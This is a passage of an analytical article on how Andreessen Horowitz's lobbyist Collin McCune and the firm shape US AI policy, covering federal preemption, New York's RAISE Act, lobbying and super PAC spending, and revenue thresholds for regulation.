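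He was also open to making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent. CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. McCune said Democrats wanted it made permanent and called the idea "relatively non-controversial", without pressing for it. Perault was more supportive and suggested that CAISI could offer a choice of benchmarks for startups and larger companies to test their models against, so that customers could compare the results.

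### The objection that punishment comes too late

The most serious problem with regulating only how AI is used is that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. If someone used an AI model to help create a dangerous virus, a long prison sentence would do little for the people it infected. The threat of prison might not deter that person, and nobody could fully recall a model once its files were public.

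Erik Torenberg, the podcast's host, raised bioterrorism and cyberattacks and asked whether use-based rules would always be enough. Perault said they conceivably might not be. He called existing law a good place to start but probably not the end, and said policy should respond when AI adds a new risk. He also argued that the legal system generally punishes wrongdoing after it happens, and that acting earlier would be like the government moving against Torenberg because it predicted he might commit a crime. He said rules made in advance probably wouldn't prevent the harm and would certainly burden startups. McCune agreed with the general approach and said he hadn't heard a fair explanation of why regulating use wasn't enough.

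The comparison with predicting crime isn't very convincing. Testing a product doesn't restrict anyone's liberty because of what they might do, and American law often requires it. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose programs McCune worked on in the House, certifies aircraft designs before airlines can carry passengers in them. In both cases the government acts early because the damage could be severe and hard to reverse.

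Perault's argument is stronger when he asks whether a particular test would work. A poor benchmark could give false reassurance while keeping competitors out. But that is a reason to improve the test or limit it to the most capable models, and his own idea for CAISI would already have companies testing models in advance. The remaining disagreement is over whether the government should ever be able to stop a release when the results are bad, and he and McCune clearly oppose giving it that power.

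### Who has spent more

McCune presents the firm's political work as an attempt to catch up. He said on the podcast that the effective altruist community had spent ten years and large sums persuading think tanks, nonprofits and lawmakers to fear AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and some of its wealthiest donors prioritize preventing AI disasters. McCune acknowledged that the industry had spent money too, but said its spending was "dwarfed" by the other side's.

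He was probably right if the comparison is with a16z's own spending up to that point. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest donor of this kind, had by then made several hundred million dollars in public grants for work on AI risk, including $55 million in 2019 to start a think tank at Georgetown University. a16z's spending on federal lobbying on all subjects from 2023 through 2025 was about a ninth of that grant.

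But much of the donors' money paid for technical research, not attempts to influence votes. Direct lobbying on their side looks much smaller. Legis1 reported that Kyle House Group, which lobbies for Open Philanthropy's political arm, earned $570,000 in a quarter from all 12 of its clients. a16z alone spent more than that in the first quarter of 2026. The rest of the industry spends far more. Eleven big technology companies and their main trade groups spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). That total covers all their issues, so only part of it went to AI.

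Election spending has weakened his claim further. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $50 million in donations from people at a16z to the AI super PAC Leading the Future. The Revolving Door Project attributes $50 million to the firm and $25 million to Andreessen personally, which may count some of the money twice. At least part of the money came after McCune spoke, since Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported $25 million in new gifts from the two founders that April. Even by the lower count, people at a16z gave the super PAC nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave to start the Georgetown think tank.

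## How much influence he has, from press reports and the replies to them

The main account of McCune's influence is Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), by Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq. They reported on February 10 that a16z was regularly "the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress who were considering something that could affect tech companies' AI plans, and that McCune was the person they called. Their sources were unnamed current and former White House and congressional aides.

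A crypto exchange's website has a longer version, presented as Birnbaum and Seddiq's *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (2026). It seems to be an English translation of a Chinese translation, so its wording is unreliable and some of its numbers may be wrong. In this version, a former White House official said a16z had a veto over nearly every AI proposal. The Revolving Door Project attributes that power to McCune personally, but the official seems to have meant the firm.

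Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Trump and his advisers listen to business leaders but that only the president has a veto. McCune said that Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy. Both statements are true of formal authority, but neither contradicts the reporting, which didn't claim that McCune had any. McCune also has a reason not to claim credit for the White House's decisions, because as a lobbyist he depends on its goodwill.

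The claim about access is fairly believable, since aides know whom they call, and people in both the White House and Congress apparently described the same habit. Aides are less reliable on whether the calls changed anything. A veto is especially hard to detect. Congress has passed little AI regulation, but we'd expect that whether or not a16z could block bills, because Congress is closely divided and struggles to pass most things.

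One critic, Doug Calidas, spoke on the record. He is the chief lobbyist at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes a16z on state AI laws, and he called the firm perhaps the most powerful single organization he had seen in recent years. He is well placed to know, though opponents sometimes exaggerate each other's power.

McCune's influence is also hard to separate from that of the people around him. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, Andreessen often talked to Trump by phone about technology, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, met frequently with a16z's government affairs team. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Congressional aides were more willing to deal with the firm's lobbyists because they believed the firm was close to Sacks and Krishnan, so a less capable lobbyist at the firm would probably have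 gotten a response from them too.

### Preemption, from the moratorium to the midterms

The best test of this influence is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because a16z has wanted it for AI and has had several chances to get it.

In May 2025, the House passed a version of Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium was an unusually blunt form of preemption because it would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The tax bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without any Democratic votes. Instead, the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. Birnbaum and Seddiq credit the defeat to Republican governors, pro-Trump influencers and child-safety groups. They attribute the attempt to the industry's allies in Congress and don't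 describe any specific role for McCune.

His part in the second attempt is clearer. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was the first person outside government whom Republicans called about the idea. He supported it and immediately helped coordinate the effort with Sacks, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

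This is the most specific account of McCune's influence, and the work it describes sounds a lot like his old job of lining up support in the House. But it comes from one unnamed aide, who said Republicans were already considering the plan when they called McCune. The plan also failed when congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in early December.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told agencies to consider withholding some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration thought too onerous. A person close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z had helped draft the order.

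They also noticed that the order relied on a legal argument a16z had been promoting. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that, even where Congress has passed no law, states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this inference the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a16z argued that bills in California and New York risked violating it, because they would impose large costs on developers in other states without making AI much safer.

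The resemblance is only weak evidence that a16z shaped the order, because the doctrine is old and any lawyer looking for ways to attack state AI laws would have thought of it. The claim about drafting is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single source and concerns the firm, not McCune in particular.

The argument may not do well in court either. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms that had to change were in other states. In *The Evidence Gap*, a16z conceded that judges almost never have the data they would need to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits, and asked policymakers to help provide it. By then xAI, an AI company a16z has backed, had sued over Colorado's AI law, partly on these grounds.

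A federal statute would settle the matter more reliably. In mid-December, a16z published a plan for one that called for making developers disclose some facts about their models, protecting children, and otherwise focusing on punishing people who misuse AI. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans were using the plan as a starting point. Calidas objected that developers would have to disclose only the most basic information. The White House released its own National AI Framework in 2026. McCune discussed it with Perault in the a16z conversation on AI policy that year, but it isn't clear how much of the framework came from the firm.

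Congress has not enacted any of this. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bipartisan draft was progress for supporters of preemption, but it covered less than a third of the original ten years, and one safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

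Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects some members to want heavy regulation but points out that Trump could veto it. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees a chance to pass a lighter law that both sides could accept.

The election probably makes McCune better placed to stop bills than to pass them. White House and Republican aides reportedly call him first. Republicans will be in the minority in Congress but will still have enough senators to block most legislation. To get preemption, he will need Democrats, who can ask for stricter federal rules in return. a16z has tried to prepare for this. In spring 2025, Andreessen and Chris Dixon attended a policy conference at the invitation of moderate House Democrats, according to someone who was there.

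### New York's RAISE Act

While Congress argued about preemption, a16z also fought individual state bills. Its best-known fight was over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. Their version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. It required them to have safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

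a16z opposed the bill directly and through the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group it helped establish in 2025. That June, the network was planning a six-figure publicity campaign against New York's AI bills, according to City & State (2025). Gounardes replied that the people opposing the bills would not drive their own children at 150 miles an hour without a seatbelt or airbag. Birnbaum and Seddiq later put the network's spending in the state at more than $350,000. a16z also paid an Albany lobbying firm $50,000 to work on the bill, by the Revolving Door Project's count.

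That September, McCune complained more generally in his essay *The Precautionary Empire* (2025) that policymakers praise entrepreneurs and then make it harder for them to compete. He opens with an unnamed US senator who praised entrepreneurs at a hearing and, later that week, proposed a law that McCune thought would make it effectively impossible for them to compete in new technologies. He doesn't identify the proposal, so readers can't check whether he described it fairly.

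Bores and a16z disagreed over which companies should count as small. Bores told Birnbaum and Seddiq that he had already agreed to apply the strictest rules only to the largest companies, and that he asked a16z's policy team how to define small, medium and large developers. He said the team suggested counting a developer as small if it earned no more than $50 billion a year from AI products, which he said would exempt practically every company in the world.

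That figure could be off by a factor of ten. It appears in the retranslated article, and translators easily make such errors because Chinese groups large numbers differently from English. It is plausible, though, given a16z's published views. The firm's own post on the subject, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), discussed even higher cutoffs as possible models.

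| Annual revenue cutoff | Where it comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | A Colorado proposal, which a16z thought too low | Appenzeller and Perault |
| $500 million | The RAISE Act in its final form | The Paypers |
| $50 billion | a16z's suggestion to Bores, by his account | Birnbaum and Seddiq |
| $100 billion | A Texas proposal | Appenzeller and Perault |
| $550 billion | A failed antitrust bill in Congress | Appenzeller and Perault |

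The last comparison is misleading because a company could also meet the antitrust bill's $550 billion threshold through its stock market value. Hardly any company has annual sales that high, so the bill would have covered most of the big technology platforms through their market value.

Appenzeller and Perault make a better case for measuring revenue instead of training costs. A finished model's cost can be hard to determine if one company trains the base model and another adapts it. A startup may also have to spend a lot on training well before it has many customers. Revenue is easier to measure and is a better sign of whether a company can afford lawyers.

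Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much weaker law in December 2025. It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

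Hochul therefore adopted the kind of threshold that a16z preferred, but at about a hundredth of the level Bores says the firm suggested. She may simply have copied California's SB 53, which uses the same figure. OpenAI and other companies also lobbied against the original bill, so a16z isn't solely responsible for weakening it. McCune's own part is even harder to determine because Kevin McKinley runs the firm's work in the states.

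Bores and Gounardes agreed with a16z that a federal standard would be better, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. But Gounardes doubted that Congress could pass one, and Bores said "the optimal version is one that exists". This seems a reasonable answer to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, especially given how little Congress has passed since.

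Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315, and this time groups that a16z funds disagreed. The American Innovators Network criticized the bill, while Build American AI, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future, supported it. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck, suggested that a16z was hedging its bets, according to the Revolving Door Project. That is possible, but Leading the Future also has major donors outside a16z, who may have wanted something different.

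### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that supports light AI regulation and a single national law in place of state ones. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Like the crypto super PAC Fairshake, it has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

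It is unclear how much the network has raised. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker by Citation Needed, White's newsletter, shows $75.1 million for the network's PACs. Much of the difference may be money that donors had promised but not yet paid, or gifts to Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

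The network's main target was Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a clear opponent of regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future didn't celebrate, which he took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible for Bores' loss.

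Calvin has a point, but even if the campaign wasn't decisive, it may have worked by showing other politicians that sponsoring an AI safety bill could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Months earlier, his colleague Sunny Gandhi had told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone he spoke to knew about the $100 million and the threat it posed. But politicians also saw Public First outspend Leading the Future on Bores's behalf, so sponsoring such a bill can attract help too.

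The general election went badly for Leading the Future. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." The network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had a little over $20 million left at the end. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

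Republicans generally had a poor year, and most of those whom either AI network supported in close races lost, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well Leading the Future chose its ads, and better evidence that its cause was unpopular. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers helped Democrats win.

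None of this directly measures McCune's work, because the super PAC is run by Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer. Still, it is closely linked to McCune's office. It shares its largest donors with his employer, and Moffatt's consulting firm used to employ Josh Arnold, one of a16z's lobbyists. The money made it riskier for lawmakers to ignore McCune, but after these results they have less reason to worry about doing so.

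### Large investments and the case for Little Tech

Critics of a16z's lobbying often say that its Little Tech argument is a cover for larger interests. The firm managed $90 billion in January 2026 and has invested in OpenAI, SpaceX and the defense company Anduril. Birnbaum and Seddiq cite PitchBook data showing that it has stakes in 10 of the world's 15 most valuable venture-backed private companies. It also makes money when large technology companies buy its startups, and it hasn't lobbied for antitrust action against the largest of those companies.

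The antitrust point is fairly weak. Many founders hope to sell to a large company, so a group that really represented startups might also oppose stricter merger rules.

McCune says his guiding principle is to protect small technology entrepreneurs and help them thrive. Jai Ramaswamy, his apparent boss, extends McCune's point about five people in a garage by arguing that large companies can accept compromises on regulation that startups can't. Some evidence supports this. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq's sources, Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on federal AI standards, while a16z rejected significant new rules for AI development. This frustrated lobbyists at companies that were supposed to be its allies. If a16z were speaking only for big technology companies, it would probably have agreed with them.

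But Ramaswamy's argument supports exempting startups in garages, and a16z has asked for much more than that. Appenzeller and Perault thought a $100 billion revenue cutoff would probably still separate Little Tech from larger companies. OpenAI would have counted as small under that cutoff or the $50 billion one that Bores remembers, because its 2025 revenue was below $50 billion.

This makes more sense as an investor's definition than as an ordinary one. A venture capital firm earns most of its profits from the few startups that become enormous, so it benefits if regulation applies to them as late as possible. a16z therefore has an interest in helping startups, including tiny ones, but also a reason to keep calling them small long after they can afford to comply.

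Small companies can also do harm. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments and described one as a network of fake accounts that passes off AI-generated ads as posts by real people. Under a16z's own approach, the law should punish deception like this whatever the company's size.
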